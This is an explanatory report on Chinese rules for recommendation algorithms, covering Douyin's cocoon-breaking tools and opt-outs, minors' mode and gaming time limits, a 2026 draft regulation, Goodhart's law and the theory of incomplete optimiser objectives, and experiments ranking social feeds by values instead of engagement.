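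A tool that changes a user's profile can lose its effect as the user watches more clips, whereas a change to the score can last. Suppose a user finishes 70% of cooking clips and 30% of science clips, and a tool resets the recommender's estimates of both rates to 50%. If the recommender gives the reset the same weight as ten past viewings of each subject, then after 20 new clips of each, the estimates will be 63% for cooking and 37% for science. Two-thirds of the original gap will have returned after forty clips. A standing bonus added to the score of science clips would stay until the user or the company removed it, although it would have to be large to put science ahead.

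#### A day trip outside the cocoon

In September 2026, Wang Yanli and Zhang Lijie of the China Research Institute for Science Popularization complained in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*, an article for the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, that platforms bury the cocoon-breaking tools deep in their settings menus and almost never promote them in the feed. As a result, they write, very few people use the tools. Those who do get what Wang and Zhang call a day trip outside the cocoon, because the feed soon narrows to their old interests unless they respond strongly and at once to the new content.

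The two researchers' article is based on observation rather than measurement. It gives no usage rate, no list of the apps they tried, and no figure for how long feeds took to narrow. They also have an interest in the outcome, because their institute exists to spread science and they want feeds to carry more of it.

There is better evidence of this kind of fading on TikTok. Computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston tested its "not interested" button, and the university's *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reports that the effect can be short-lived. According to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), the recommender gradually returns to its earlier behavior unless the user keeps giving the same feedback. A co-author of the study, Piotr Sapiezynski, found it unclear why platforms would offer the button if it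 doesn't work. TikTok is a separate app under different laws, but the mechanism is probably similar, since both companies' systems learn mainly from what people watch.

A feed may narrow again because of the user's own behaviour. Someone who asks for science and then swipes past every science clip sends the recommender two conflicting signals, and the swipes are more recent and more frequent. The designer has to decide which signal counts. A recommender built to maximise viewing will follow the swipes, even though the user may have pressed the button to get help overriding that habit.

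Some of Wang and Zhang's proposals would give users more control over the feed. They want official design guidelines that put the tools for this in a prominent place, yearly prompts to tell people about them, and independent tests, with published rankings, of how easy they are to find. They also suggest a separate "knowledge mode" that users could switch on.

Their other main proposal is for platforms to keep a white list of authoritative science sources, such as national research institutes and good universities, and give their posts extra weight when they first appear. This is a value bonus with a label based on the source, and it would apply without users pressing anything. It might well widen people's feeds, but it replaces the user's choice with an approved list, even though the article begins with the problem of users not having enough control.

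### When Douyin's feed ignored everyone's interests

On the evening of 31 August 2026, many Douyin users began to see videos unrelated to their interests. According to Ifeng Tech's *抖音回应“推荐视频突然变难看”* (2026), they complained of health tips and AI-made short dramas, and said the feed felt like a channel for the middle-aged and elderly. Li Yutong's *抖音推荐算法突然大面积错乱* (2026), in National Business Daily, reports that some users thought their accounts had been stolen. Tapping "not interested" did not help. A topic about how bad Douyin's recommendations had become topped Weibo's hot list, with 550 million reads. Customer service blamed "system optimisation" and could not say when the feed would recover.

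If Wang and Zhang are right that few people use the opt-out and the cocoon tools, people may be unable to find the controls, or they may be content with the feed they have. The malfunction gives some support to the second explanation, because a large number of people had a feed that ignored their tastes for a day and hated it.

The malfunction didn't closely resemble an opt-out, though. Users hadn't chosen it, and the same unwanted clips kept coming back. Wallstreetcn's *算法机制错乱，抖音突发大面积服务异常* (2026) reports that search pages were also blank and private messages would not send. An opt-out feed of good popular videos might have annoyed far fewer people. The 550 million reads also count page views, not people, and users who didn't mind the change had no reason to post about it.

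Li reports that some users said they usually complain about repetitive recommendations and information cocoons, but did not want the cocoon broken this way. They wanted a wider feed that still suited them. The opt-out does not offer that, because it removes personalization altogether. The 2025 tools are closer to what these users wanted, but unfortunately they seem to be hidden and short-lived.

Xiong's experience on Zhihu illustrates a third possible reason for low use. Some people may try the switch and go back because the resulting feed is so poor. Anyone counting settings would assume they were satisfied with personalisation, although they had rejected only one bad alternative.

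#### An experiment with 1,200 users

*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) describes a planned experiment that could separate some of these reasons. It would randomly assign 1,200 Douyin users to three groups of 400. One group would first read that turning personalisation off can reduce overuse and, a week later, that it can broaden their sources of information. Another would read the same messages in reverse order. The control group would read unrelated text of similar length.

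The study's main outcomes are whether people turn personalisation off and how long they spend on Douyin. Participants upload a screenshot of the switch to show whether it is off. Some people may turn personalisation off and later back on, so the surveys ask why, and a final survey follows four weeks after the others. The study was scheduled to run from 18 May to 6 July 2025, but the public registration contains no results.

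To take the screenshots, every participant has to find the personalisation switch, including those in the control group. If hardly anyone in that group then turns personalisation off, obscure menus can't be the whole reason people leave it on. If many do, they can't have been very content with the personalised feed.

The registration gives no figure for how many people use the opt-out now. To work out the smallest effect they could detect, Gao, Lyu and Meng assumed a standard deviation of 0.5, which is the most cautious assumption for a yes-or-no outcome and corresponds to half of all users opting out. On that basis, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points between two groups. If only about 5% of users opted out, the same sample could detect a difference of about four points, because the outcome would vary less.

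### The same duty in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed not based on profiling and to pay for annual independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first public audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024.

The auditors checked the same duty in quite different ways. YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the changes affected what was recommended. On Facebook and Instagram, the auditors checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. TikTok's auditors said they could not get enough evidence to tell whether the options had properly altered the recommendations throughout the period.

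Across the reports, TikTok's auditors gave it negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. Solarova and colleagues find this inconsistent, and it gives auditors a reason not to look too closely. They mainly object that an auditor can confirm that a non-profiling option exists without showing that profiling has stopped. The platform might use less data and still infer the user's tastes from the rest.

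TikTok's explanations for why it shows a video can be wrong, so a user who has opted out can't rely on them to check whether the opt-out worked. An earlier study found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

European and Chinese inspectors thus face the same problem. Solarova and colleagues in Europe and Zhang Nan and colleagues in China both propose sock-puppet audits as the solution. Europe has the advantage that outsiders can read and criticise its audit reports, whereas the self-assessments that Chinese companies file are confidential.

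### Do information cocoons exist?

The 2025 tools are based on the assumption that recommenders shut people into cocoons. The idea comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who worried that people would choose only information that pleased them and lose contact with other views. It contains two claims that are easy to confuse: that a feed covers few subjects, and that it presents few opinions.

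The sock-puppet audits found mixed results on the range of subjects users were shown. One news app's feed narrowed to a single hobby, while personalised news on Douyin became more varied.

Qu Runze and Xu Jinghong (2026), in *解构“信息茧房”*, analysed an August 2024 survey of 509 users of recommendation apps, 45% of whom said they spent more than five hours a day on such apps. People who found their apps more personalised also described their information as narrower, with a correlation of 0.35 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The link was stronger, at 0.44, for people who said they preferred information that confirmed their beliefs. People who felt they understood how the app chose its content described their information as slightly wider.

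The survey recorded users' opinions of their feeds at one moment, and Qu and Xu say that the results do not establish cause and effect. Part of the correlation may also come from the wording, because users who agree that recommendations fit their interests (an item on personalisation) are likely to agree that online content usually matches their interests and views (an item on cocoons). The stronger link between cocoons and a preference for agreeable information suggests that users do some of the narrowing themselves, in which case an opt-out would only partly help.

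Qu and Xu acknowledge that the wider research is inconsistent. They cite a 2024 study of a Chinese video platform, which reports in its title that heavy users "fail to fall into filter bubbles", a closely related idea. They also cite a large Facebook study, which found that content from like-minded sources was common but did not polarise people.

The evidence that personalisation narrows people's opinions is weaker still. In the 2022 log-out experiment, four weeks without a personalised Douyin feed did not change how polarised people's opinions were. A month may be too short to undo years of viewing, and with about 75 people in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

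State media still treat the information cocoon as established fact. In November 2026 the People's Daily, in *读懂注意力的公共分量*, described someone who likes one video about love and marriage before going to sleep. The feed then shows sweet romances, warnings about blind dates and quarrels over bride prices. The newspaper argues that these videos raise romantic hopes or create a fear of marriage, and that they form a cocoon without the viewer noticing. The feed in this example is narrow in subject, but it still shows more than one side of marriage, because romances and bride-price quarrels give opposite impressions of it.

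## Did the limits on addictive design reduce use?

The rules on addiction make companies responsible for restraining feeds, whereas opt-outs and cocoon tools leave that to users. Article 8 of the Provisions bans models that lead users of any age into addiction, while Article 18 and later rules for minors limit what children see and for how long. Platforms have built the limits for children, but the best measurements can't show whether children's total use fell. No platform appears to have documented a ranking change meant to shorten adults' viewing.

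### A timer is easier to build than a definition

A time limit for children needs an identity check and a timer. An inspector can test both by logging in as a registered twelve-year-old and waiting for the app to close. The ban on addictive models is harder to test because the Provisions don't define addiction.

Medicine has no settled standard for overuse. The World Health Organization added "gaming disorder" to its classification of diseases in 2019, but researchers still dispute the diagnosis, and short video has no entry of its own. There is no agreed definition of heavy gaming either. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) cites three: two or more hours a day, more than 30 hours a week, and more than four hours a day on six days a week. Someone who plays for three hours every day is a heavy player under only the first definition.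 Some large studies also find that total playtime explains little of the difference in people's wellbeing, so a threshold in hours could include people who are fine and miss some who are in trouble.

Hours alone would not show that the recommender caused the heavy use, either. A platform could test this by giving a random group of users a different ranking. Suppose 3% of users on the current model watch for more than four hours a day, against 2% on a plainer one. The current model then causes about one user in a hundred to exceed four hours. To turn this into a rule, a regulator would have to choose the hours threshold, the plainer model and the largest acceptable difference. The Provisions contain none of these, so a company could point to a pop-up suggesting a break as its anti-addiction measure and leave the ranking unchanged.

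### How minors' mode works

*移动互联网未成年人模式发展定位、存在问题与创新路径* (Fang Zengquan, Wu Jingjing and Yang Shuyi, 2026), a study from Beijing Normal University, traces the development of minors' mode from the "anti-addiction system" that short-video platforms launched in 2019 under the CAC's guidance. The early versions limited when and for how long a child could watch. Social media, news and long-video platforms later added their own modes, but each app ran its mode separately, so a child who had used up the time on one could open another.

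In September 2021, Douyin made its youth mode compulsory for users under 14 who had registered with their real identity, limited them to 40 minutes a day and closed the app to them overnight. Games had faced compulsory limits since 2019.

| Date | Whom it covers | Time allowed | When it is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Online gamers under 18 | 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays | 10pm to 8am |
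| September 2021 | Online gamers under 18 | One hour on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays | At all times except 8pm to 9pm on those days |
| September 2021 | Registered Douyin users under 14 | 40 minutes a day | 10pm to 6am |
| August 2023 (proposal) | Users of minors' mode | 40 minutes a day under 8, one hour from 8 to 15, two hours at 16 and 17 | 10pm to 6am |

The last row comes from the draft of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Development of Minor Mode on the Mobile Internet* (2023). Parents could opt out of the mode, according to the South China Morning Post's *China drafts new rules to curb internet addiction among children and teens*. Some foreign coverage, such as PocketGamer.biz's *China's game restrictions aren't working*, described the proposed two-hour limit and night closure as already in force.

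The final guidelines of November 2024 tried to solve the problem of separate modes by linking the phone, the apps and the app store. A parent turns the mode on once, on the phone, and the apps and app store switch to it too. Several phone makers and platforms built this in 2025. Parents can set a daily total, different limits for holidays and reminders to take a break, and can choose necessary apps that stay available after time runs out. Some phones also let parents manage a child's apps remotely.

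The mode limits how long children can watch and shows them only selected content, such as the clips in Douyin's approved pool. A child who avoids the mode is subject to neither limit.

The State Council's *未成年人网络保护条例* (2023), a regulation on protecting minors online that names the socialist core values as its guide, has also applied since January 2024. According to an official briefing reposted by the Zhengzhou government, companies must promptly change any content, function or rule that may cause addiction in minors, and report publicly each year on their work against addiction. This duty covers feed design, since autoplay and ranking are functions. But to make a company change its ranking, an inspector would still have to show that the ranking may cause addiction, which is much harder than showing that a timer doesn't work.

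### What happened when China limited gaming

The best measurements of a compulsory timer come from games. Zendle and colleagues obtained records from Unity, an American company whose software many developers use to build games and track play. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in mainland China over 22 weeks, half before the limit began on 1 November 2019 and half after. They contain about 2.4 billion player profiles, which is more than China's population, so some people must have several.

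The researchers counted a profile as playing heavily in a week if it logged more than four hours a day on six days. They decided in advance that the odds of heavy play would have to double or halve to matter in practice. At a reviewer's request, they repeated the comparison for the stricter limit of 1 September 2021.

| Measure | Before the 2019 limit | After it | Before the 2021 limit | After it |
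|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profiles playing heavily in a week | 0.77% | 0.88% | 0.44% | 0.59% |
| Average play per profile per week | 1.64 hours | 1.76 hours | 1.29 hours | 1.51 hours |

Play went up after both limits. Zendle and colleagues do not conclude that the limits backfired, because the increases were well below their threshold. Heavy play also rose more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and several other countries in 2019 than in China. They also followed 10,000 profiles and found that each became less likely to play heavily over the weeks, probably because people tire of a game. But after the limit took effect, the odds of heavy play were about 25% higher than expected from this decline.

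The researchers tested several objections that reviewers raised before publication. If children had opened new accounts to get round the limit, installations should have risen, but they fell from about 127 million a week to 119 million. Public holidays could not have hidden a drop in play, since more of them came in the weeks before the limit. A comparison with players elsewhere in East Asia also showed no significant change in China.

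#### The missing ages

The main problem, which none of these checks solves, is that the records don't include players' ages. The researchers pointed this out, as did The Star's *Researchers question the effectiveness of China's game time restrictions for minors* (2023). Ages matter because the limit applied only to minors, and most players are adults.

Tencent, a leading Chinese games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity records, a limit that stopped all of them from playing heavily would have cut the rate of heavy play only from 0.77% to roughly 0.72%. The rate often changed by more than that from one week to the next. To reach the researchers' threshold, heavy play would have had to fall by about half, which the limit could achieve only if about half the heavy players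 were minors.

Zendle and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. The records fit that explanation, but they would fit almost as well if the policy had completely succeeded among children and adults had played a little more. The 2021 figures also suggest that the averages mostly reflect adults' play. Average play rose by 17% after term began, even though the eleven weeks before September 2021 included most of the school summer holidays, when children have the most time to play.

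#### Tencent's own count

By 2024, minors' share of the time spent on Tencent's games in China had fallen to 0.2%, the lowest on record, which Fang, Wu and Yang take as evidence that compulsory limits work. The 2021 rule cut the time minors could play in an ordinary week by 71%, from ten and a half hours to three. But their share of playtime fell by about 97% between September 2020 and 2024, so the shorter hours alone don't explain the drop.

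Some children presumably gave up Tencent's games, since a single fixed hour is easy to miss. Others may have played on an adult's account, and Tencent would count them as adults unless it caught them. In a 2025 survey that Fang, Wu and Yang report, 22% of minors said that the anti-addiction systems in games don't work because there are many ways to play without limits.

Children may also have moved to other companies' games. The Unity records cover more than a million games, many probably from small developers that can't easily check players' identities. If Tencent enforced the limit well while smaller companies ignored it, both sets of figures would be right. Zendle and colleagues say heavy players may have moved to small games, but advise caution because the increase they measured was so small.

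### What carries over to feeds

As with games, children can avoid a video app's child timer by using an adult's account or by switching to another app. Putting the limit on the phone is meant to stop them from switching apps to get more time.

Enforcement should be easier for video than for games. Douyin and Kuaishou dominate short video, so an inspector can cover most of the market by checking two companies, while game inspectors face tens of thousands.

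But the limits on games are compulsory for every minor, while minors' mode has mostly been voluntary. The limits also leave the games themselves unchanged, whereas minors' mode replaces the usual feed with approved clips, which gives children another reason to avoid it. If a voluntary mode fails to reduce viewing, that may only be because few children use it, so its failure wouldn't show that a compulsory mode would fail too.

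The gaming evidence has no bearing on the ban on addictive models, because a timer leaves the ranking as it was.

### Who uses minors' mode?

In the 2025 survey, 23.9% of minors said they used the mode often or always, and 48.3% had never used it or did not know about it. Only 27% of parents said they often switched it on. Fang, Wu and Yang give no sample size, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but most minors clearly did not use the mode regularly.

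The paper also reports that 86% of minors spent no more than three hours a day online, including 55% who spent less than one hour, and presents this as evidence that the mode restrains use. The mode can't be the main reason if fewer than a quarter of minors use it regularly. School, homework and parents who take the phone away probably matter more. The paper doesn't compare children who use the mode with similar children who don't. Even that comparison would be doubtful, because parents who switch the mode on are likely to be stricter in other ways.

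A minority reported spending far longer online, with about 14% online for more than three hours a day and 3% for more than eight. China had more than 200 million internet users aged 6 to 19 in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China drafts guidelines to strengthen online protection for minors* (2026). If the survey's percentages applied to all of them, about 28 million would be online for more than three hours a day.

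Fang, Wu and Yang attribute the low use partly to the mode's content. Platforms fill it mainly with popular science and lessons, while children mostly go online to watch amusing videos, play games and chat. Many versions of the mode turn off social functions altogether. Some platforms improve the content only during school holidays, and some don't let children change the interests they chose at the start. Platforms have little commercial reason to improve the mode because they have no established way to make money from it.

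The other weakness is in identifying children. Most platforms still rely mainly on the age a user states and on a phone number, so the mode depends on children being honest and parents paying attention. Children also use adults' accounts. China Daily's *Safety campaign stems improper online activity* (2026) reports that some live-stream hosts lured children into sending tips through their parents' accounts, and that WeChat's video service has added an identity check for users it suspects are underage. When children watch on a parent's account, the statistics also understate their use and overstate the parent's.

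Fang, Wu and Yang want to make the mode more attractive by matching recommendations to each child's age, understanding and interests. This would probably persuade more children to stay in the mode, but it would also bring back the personalisation that makes the ordinary feed hard to stop watching, although with safer clips and a timer. Their proposed system would gradually move each child from entertainment towards science, culture and creative work. To do this, it would need an objective other than viewing time, or it would tend to return to whatever the child watches longest.

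### The draft of September 2026

The CAC now wants to make minors' mode compulsory for under-16s. On 18 September 2026 it published a draft State Council regulation, *国务院关于保障未成年人健康安全使用网络的规定（征求意见稿）*, that would let companies offer them video, live streams, games and social media only through that mode. Until now, parents and children have mostly decided for themselves whether to use it, the law scholar Yuan Ningning told CCTV News (2026) in *未成年人网络保护新规公开征求意见 25条细则织密制度之网*. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds could still use the ordinary versions, though the draft encourages companies to offer them the mode too.

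Guan Cong notes in Caixin's *未成年人用网拟定新规* (2026) that several other countries have restricted social media for under-16s. China's draft would keep younger children on the apps but change what they see. It would also ban some services for all minors, including virtual companions and social networking with strangers. The ban on social networking with strangers would have a narrow exception for older teenagers who support themselves.

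The draft deals with the weaknesses in the survey fairly directly:

- Companies must be able to recognise minors, using a combination of identity documents, the national online identity service, one-off face checks and patterns of behaviour.
- Once a platform identifies a user as under 16, it must switch the services concerned to minors' mode, and it must give people who have been misidentified a way to appeal.
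- Phone makers must prevent children from bypassing the mode, and the industry ministry will test the mode before it licenses a phone for use on the network.
- Companies must file details of their mode with the CAC, which will check the filings every year.

Platforms with large numbers of young users would also have to report how much people use the mode. In February 2026, the CAC and seven other authorities adopted a procedure for identifying such platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration adopted measures for identifying internet platform service providers*. The reports could show how many children a platform keeps in the mode, but the draft does not require anyone to publish them.

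Recognising more children also burdens more adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app has 100 million adult users and 10 million users under 16, and its software recognises 90% of the children but mistakes 1% of the adults for children. The software would put nine million children into the mode, along with one million adults, who would have to prove their age. One million children would still have the ordinary feed. If the company made the software stricter to reach them, the software would also mistake more adults for children.

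The draft sets no daily limit in minutes and leaves the details of the mode to national standards. It also doesn't define addiction, although Article 4 forbids services that induce addiction in minors and Article 8 forbids algorithm models that induce emotional dependence, addiction or overspending in minors.

These two bans carry different penalties. A company that breaches Article 4, for example by failing to put under-16s into minors' mode, could be fined up to a million yuan, ten times the maximum in the Provisions. If its illegal income is a million yuan or more, the fine could be up to ten times that income. Article 8 isn't on the list of articles that carry these fines, so other laws would determine the penalty for an addictive model. A regulator could still try to punish an addictive feed as an addictive service under Article 4, but would have to prove that it is addictive. It is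 much easier to prove that a company failed to switch a known twelve-year-old to minors' mode, so most companies will probably spend their money on avoiding that.

The public could comment on the draft until 17 October, and the State Council does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. In its explanation, the CAC acknowledges that internet addiction still needs attention, seven years after the first anti-addiction systems.

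### Adults and the incentive to keep them watching

Adults have no compulsory timer whose effect could be tested. Total viewing time would also be a poor measure of what Article 8 achieved. The Provisions took effect in March 2022. Many Chinese cities spent weeks in lockdown that year, and the country dropped most of its Covid restrictions in December. A fall in viewing over the next year could just mean that people were going out again.

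The apps have also changed. China Daily's *Short-form dramas growing fast* (2026) calls micro-dramas one of the strongest drivers of engagement in a crowded market, and reports that ByteDance's drama app, Hongguo, has overtaken its AI assistant, Doubao, in users. If Douyin's ranking became less addictive while Hongguo attracted people with micro-dramas, total time spent on the apps could rise even though Douyin had complied.

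The best evidence that a feed's design affects how much adults use it is the 2022 log-out experiment, after which participants used Douyin less. If reduced personalisation caused the drop, a company could reduce heavy use by personalising its feed less. Platforms could also give viewing time less weight when ranking clips, or stop queuing more clips after an hour. Any of these changes would probably reduce their advertising income.

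Douyin says that users who feel hooked tend to leave, which would give it a commercial reason not to hook them. This is plausible for some people, since someone disgusted to find themselves still watching at two in the morning may well delete the app. Douyin, which says it cares about long-term retention, would then lose that person's viewing for good.

But the loss of users has to be large to outweigh the gain in daily viewing. Suppose people watch for 60 minutes a day and 2% of them leave each month, so the average user stays for 50 months. If a new model raises viewing to 66 minutes a day, the company gains viewing time overall as long as fewer than 2.2% of users leave each month. In this example, a 10% increase in daily viewing raises total viewing time unless it also makes people at least 10% more likely to leave.

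Retention also doesn't distinguish satisfied users from those who want to stop and keep failing, because both open the app every day for years. Douyin's argument covers people who feel hooked and manage to leave, but a ban on addiction is presumably meant above all for those who don't manage it. To tell the two groups of daily users apart, a platform would have to ask people whether they had meant to watch for so long. It would then have to give their answers more weight in the ranking than the time they spent watching.

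## What does the record show about specifying values for an optimiser?

An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever makes a chosen number as large as possible, as a recommender does with its ranking score. Every optimiser's objective leaves something out, because its designers can't list everything people care about. A platform that ranks clips for retention, for example, leaves out whether people wanted to stay. Designers also often need a proxy for the things they do list. Economists and computer scientists have worked out some of the consequences, and research teams outside China have tried ranking feeds by values instead of engagement.

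### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The best-known wording of Goodhart's law is more general: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), attempts to formalise the law mathematically began only recently.

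Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which it can happen.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for ordinary errors that raise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. Suppose a classifier scores how uplifting each clip is, and half the variation in its scores comes from real quality and half from random error. A clip that scores 20 points above average will then, on average, be only 10 points better than average, so choosing by score still helps, but less than it seems to.

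Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimising a measure pushes it beyond the range in which people observed its link to the goal. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Viewers may be content with one moving rescue video a day, but that is little evidence that they would be content with fifty.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure without changing what it was meant to track. A teacher does this by raising grades without teaching students more. An app that deletes the label "domineering boss" from its search menu may have done the same.

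Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Creators who stage rescues because a feed favours them are doing something similar.

The damage from optimising a measure depends on how wrong the measure can be. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that harm becomes more likely when the gap between measure and goal has a "long tail", meaning that very large errors are not vanishingly rare. Users of a feed see only the top of the ranking, so if the classifier badly overrates one clip in a thousand, that clip may well be among the few that people watch.

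### What happens when an objective leaves something out

Even accurate measures can cause trouble if the objective omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a machine an incomplete objective. They assume that:

- the person cares about *L* attributes of the world and prefers more of each;
- resources are limited, so beyond some point, more of one attribute means less of another;
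- the objective rewards only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is less than *L*, and ignores the rest;
- the machine eventually pushes the objective as high as it can go.

If the optimisation converges, every unmeasured attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the optimiser could reduce it further to gain a little more of a measured attribute, so the process would not have converged.

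The gains could still outweigh the losses. The main theorem gives a condition under which they don't. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. If so, and if an ignored attribute can fall far enough, the machine will drive total value below any level someone names. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that this harm isn't guaranteed without the condition. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition, because each extra unit of an attribute then adds less and less value for the resources it uses.

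The paper's example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety and community well-being. The argument also works with two. Suppose a platform values viewing and its users' well-being equally, but the objective contains only viewing. The platform can reach any combination of the two whose squares add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on their screens.

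| Stage | Viewing (in the objective) | Well-being (left out) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| Later | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The best total is about 14.1, with both attributes at about 7.1. An engineer who looks only at viewing sees an improvement in every row, including the last, where viewing rises by 0.4 and well-being falls by 2.8. An incomplete objective can look like a good idea because everybody gains in the early rows.

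If the platform adds positive content to the objective, the objective covers two of the three attributes, under the same limit of 100. The machine ends with about 7.1 each of viewing and positive content, for a total of 14.1, compared with 10 when the objective covers viewing alone. The added term helps, but well-being still falls to zero, and the best possible total is 17.3. This assumes that the platform can measure positive content directly. If it has only a label, Goodhart's law applies as well.

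#### The remedies

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive is to forbid the machine from changing anything left out of the objective, so that every gain in the objective is a real gain. But designers would have to protect a large set of things, many of which they haven't thought of.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals, with the option of replacing the objective or switching the machine off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the machine might wreck an ignored attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine reduces an ignored attribute only to gain more of a measured one. Under that assumption, small steps are sure to improve matters if the objective contains whatever currently adds the most value for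 the resources it uses. In the two-attribute example, viewing is the right objective until it reaches about 7.1, after which the person should stop the machine or change its objective.

This works only if the machine changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people respond. Combining the two remedies, by changing the objective often and freezing everything else, produces the best possible outcome in the model.

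The CAC's campaigns somewhat resemble repeated intervention, but the campaign on algorithms took months, whereas Douyin updates its predictions within minutes. A compulsory timer for children is closer to the first remedy, because the time limit stays fixed however the ranking changes.

### Do the predictions fit the Chinese record?

The theory predicts that when a value term is added to a feed, the measured part will improve, the unmeasured part will suffer, and people will put their effort into the label.

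Platforms improved on the things officials could count. Apps have opt-out switches, and platforms have corrected or added many content labels. Nobody has published measurements of positive content in personalised feeds from before and after the rules.

The evidence that unmeasured things got worse is weaker. Companies made the controls hard to find and showed sparse pages to users who opted out, which shows that they neglected the quality of the choices they were required to offer. But that neglect doesn't show that anything got worse, and nobody outside the companies tracked users' satisfaction over the period.

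Staged rescues are the best evidence that people work to earn the label instead of doing what it stands for, although nobody has shown that a legal duty or a ranking bonus caused the staging.

All of this assumes that platforms put the value into the ranking. If Douyin's formula gives positive energy no weight or a trivial one, we can learn very little from its feed about what happens when a company adds a value to an objective.

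### Feeds ranked by values instead of engagement

Researchers abroad have tested this more directly, usually with a browser extension that reorders posts on the user's own computer. This lets them assign people to different rankings at random without needing the platform's permission.

#### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets collected in February 2023 for each of 806 Twitter users. One set contained the ten tweets that the engagement ranking put first, and the other contained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The researchers asked the users about each tweet. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. A standard deviation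 measures how much scores usually vary, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally considered small.

Overall, users valued the engagement-ranked tweets only slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they valued the political ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations. In Twitter's earlier internal tests, engagement ranking had made people spend longer on the site. Time on the site was therefore a poor proxy for what these users said they wanted from political tweets.

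Milli and colleagues next simulated a feed by re-sorting the same tweets, about twenty per person, according to the users' answers. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because the re-sorting removed tweets from the other political side, and with them hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, which suggests that users' wishes and a social value can complement each other in a ranking.

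#### Tests on real feeds

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and move them down a fixed experimental feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on people's own X feeds. A language model scored political posts on eight factors, including support for partisan violence and distrust of opponents, and flagged any post that showed at least four. The experiment moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and showed other participants more of them than usual. Each group was compared with a control group whose feeds were unchanged.

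The experiment changed people's feeds for only a week, after three days of normal use. People who saw fewer hostile posts became slightly warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became cooler by a similar amount. The size of the warming is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts.

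The longest and largest of these experiments ran for six months around the 2024 US election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X at once and compared five rankings with the platforms' own:

- promoting posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- promoting those posts and also demoting insults and outrage;
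- replacing political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes;
- replacing political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would value;
- adding news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

A team led by William Brady did something similar on Bluesky, whose open design let the researchers build the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that 2,000 users received either an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, or one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters. The engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the 2024 election, and nearly 80% more after it.

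| Experiment | People and duration | Effect of the value-based feed | Cost in engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* | One session with a fixed feed | Average partisan animosity of 69.3, against 74.8 with an engagement feed | No significant difference in time |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 people, ten days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party | None detected in the preprint |
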